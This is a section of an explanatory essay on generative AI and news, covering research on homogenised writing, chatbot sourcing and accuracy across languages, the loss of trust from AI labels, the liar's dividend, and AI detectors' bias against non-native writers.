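If many press officers and reporters use the same few models, their copy may start to sound the same. The closest experiment is about fiction. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers get ideas for a short story from an LLM. Readers rated those stories as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more than stories written without that help. News has to stick to facts, so the effect could be smaller or show up mainly in the choice of angle.

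Most of the sameness in news comes from shared agency copy or shared owners. These explain most of the near-copies that Metales and colleagues counted, which date from before ChatGPT. AI may make this sameness less visible without making it less common, since a site can now reword an agency story in seconds. Readers of two sites would then see different sentences but learn the same facts from one reporter.

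Chatbots have a mixed effect on what the public learns. Suzgun and colleagues found that each chatbot drew on a noticeably different set of sources for the same events, so people who use different chatbots may learn different things. But when chatbots answered questions in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and their accuracy was 79%, against 89% to 91% in the other languages. Those readers got an English summary instead of local reporting, and it often lacked the detail they had asked about.

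### Whether trust falls, even in true reports

Several experiments show that people trust news less when it is labelled as AI-produced. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Many participants assumed the label meant AI had done everything, so labelling a true story that a reporter had only tidied up with AI would still cause most of the same loss of trust.

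Toff and Simon (2025), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, found that Americans trusted a news organisation less when it labelled an article as AI-generated, although they didn't judge the article to be less accurate or fair. Listing the article's sources removed most of the loss of trust. This supports telling readers when a story is based on a press release and linking to the release, so they can judge the material instead of the software. But Toff and Simon didn't test a label for company material, and survey participants pay more attention to labels than people scrolling on a phone.

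These results give publishers a reason not to label AI use. The few newspaper articles that disclosed it in the earlier audit may have lost readers' trust as a result. A publisher that hides its AI use risks a larger loss of trust if readers find out, although these experiments don't measure that.

People may also come to doubt accurate reports. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) told more than 15,000 Americans about real political scandals. Politicians who falsely dismissed a written report as misinformation kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic largely failed against video, and it didn't lower general trust in the media. Companies could try the same response to a critical story, and it might work better as people grow used to fabricated news. Edikan Umoh's *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists*, published by the Global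 Investigative Journalism Network, describes a company that bought dozens of genuine publications and filled them with articles under more than 50 invented or doubtful author names. Umoh warns that such cases could make the public less responsive to real investigations, but cites no measurement of this effect.

Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told Columbia Journalism Review that trust in authorship suffers when readers have to wonder whether what they are reading is real. Spero has a commercial interest in this concern because Pangram sells AI-detection software, and constant reminders to check for AI may also encourage doubt. In surveys that Suzgun and colleagues cite, about half of Americans who get news from chatbots had seen items they believed were inaccurate, and a third found it hard to tell what was true.

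AI can't explain most of the decline in trust. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, six years before ChatGPT. The label experiments measured a real effect on single headlines and articles, but any effect on trust in the news as a whole is still a guess.

### What the public gains

Readers can now see a company's statement for themselves, which was difficult when releases went only to journalists. Reading the original can be better even than reading a checked story. Somebody who read the parliamentary committee's own release on tax credits would have avoided the mistake the *Express* printed. Listed companies also use newswires to publish results that investors need quickly and in full, and an answer engine that quotes these figures accurately saves people from searching a long document.

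Small organisations may gain more. *Newsworthy Blog* describes how the Comfort Area Foundation, in a small Texas town, set up a fund after severe floods and issued one release about its new donation site. The fund soon appeared near the top of search results and in AI summaries. Newsworthy sells release distribution and chose the example, and few other pages compete in a search for flood relief in Comfort. Even so, people who wanted to donate could find the fund without a newspaper reporting on it first.

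AI may plausibly help people who pitch in a second language, but this is mostly inferred. An LLM can correct their English in seconds, so an editor is less likely to reject a sound pitch because of its grammar. Doshi and Hauser found that the least creative writers gained most from AI ideas, which suggests that AI helps less skilled writers most. Suspicion of AI text could cancel the gain. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven early detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Current detectors wrongly flag human text far less often, but they may correctly flag a truthful pitch as AI text because a second-language writer accepted an LLM's corrections.

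It's less clear that releases have become easier to read. LLMs usually write tidy, grammatical prose, and the summaries that marketers now add for answer engines help people too. But releases have also been getting longer, and nobody has shown that the longer ones contain more facts.
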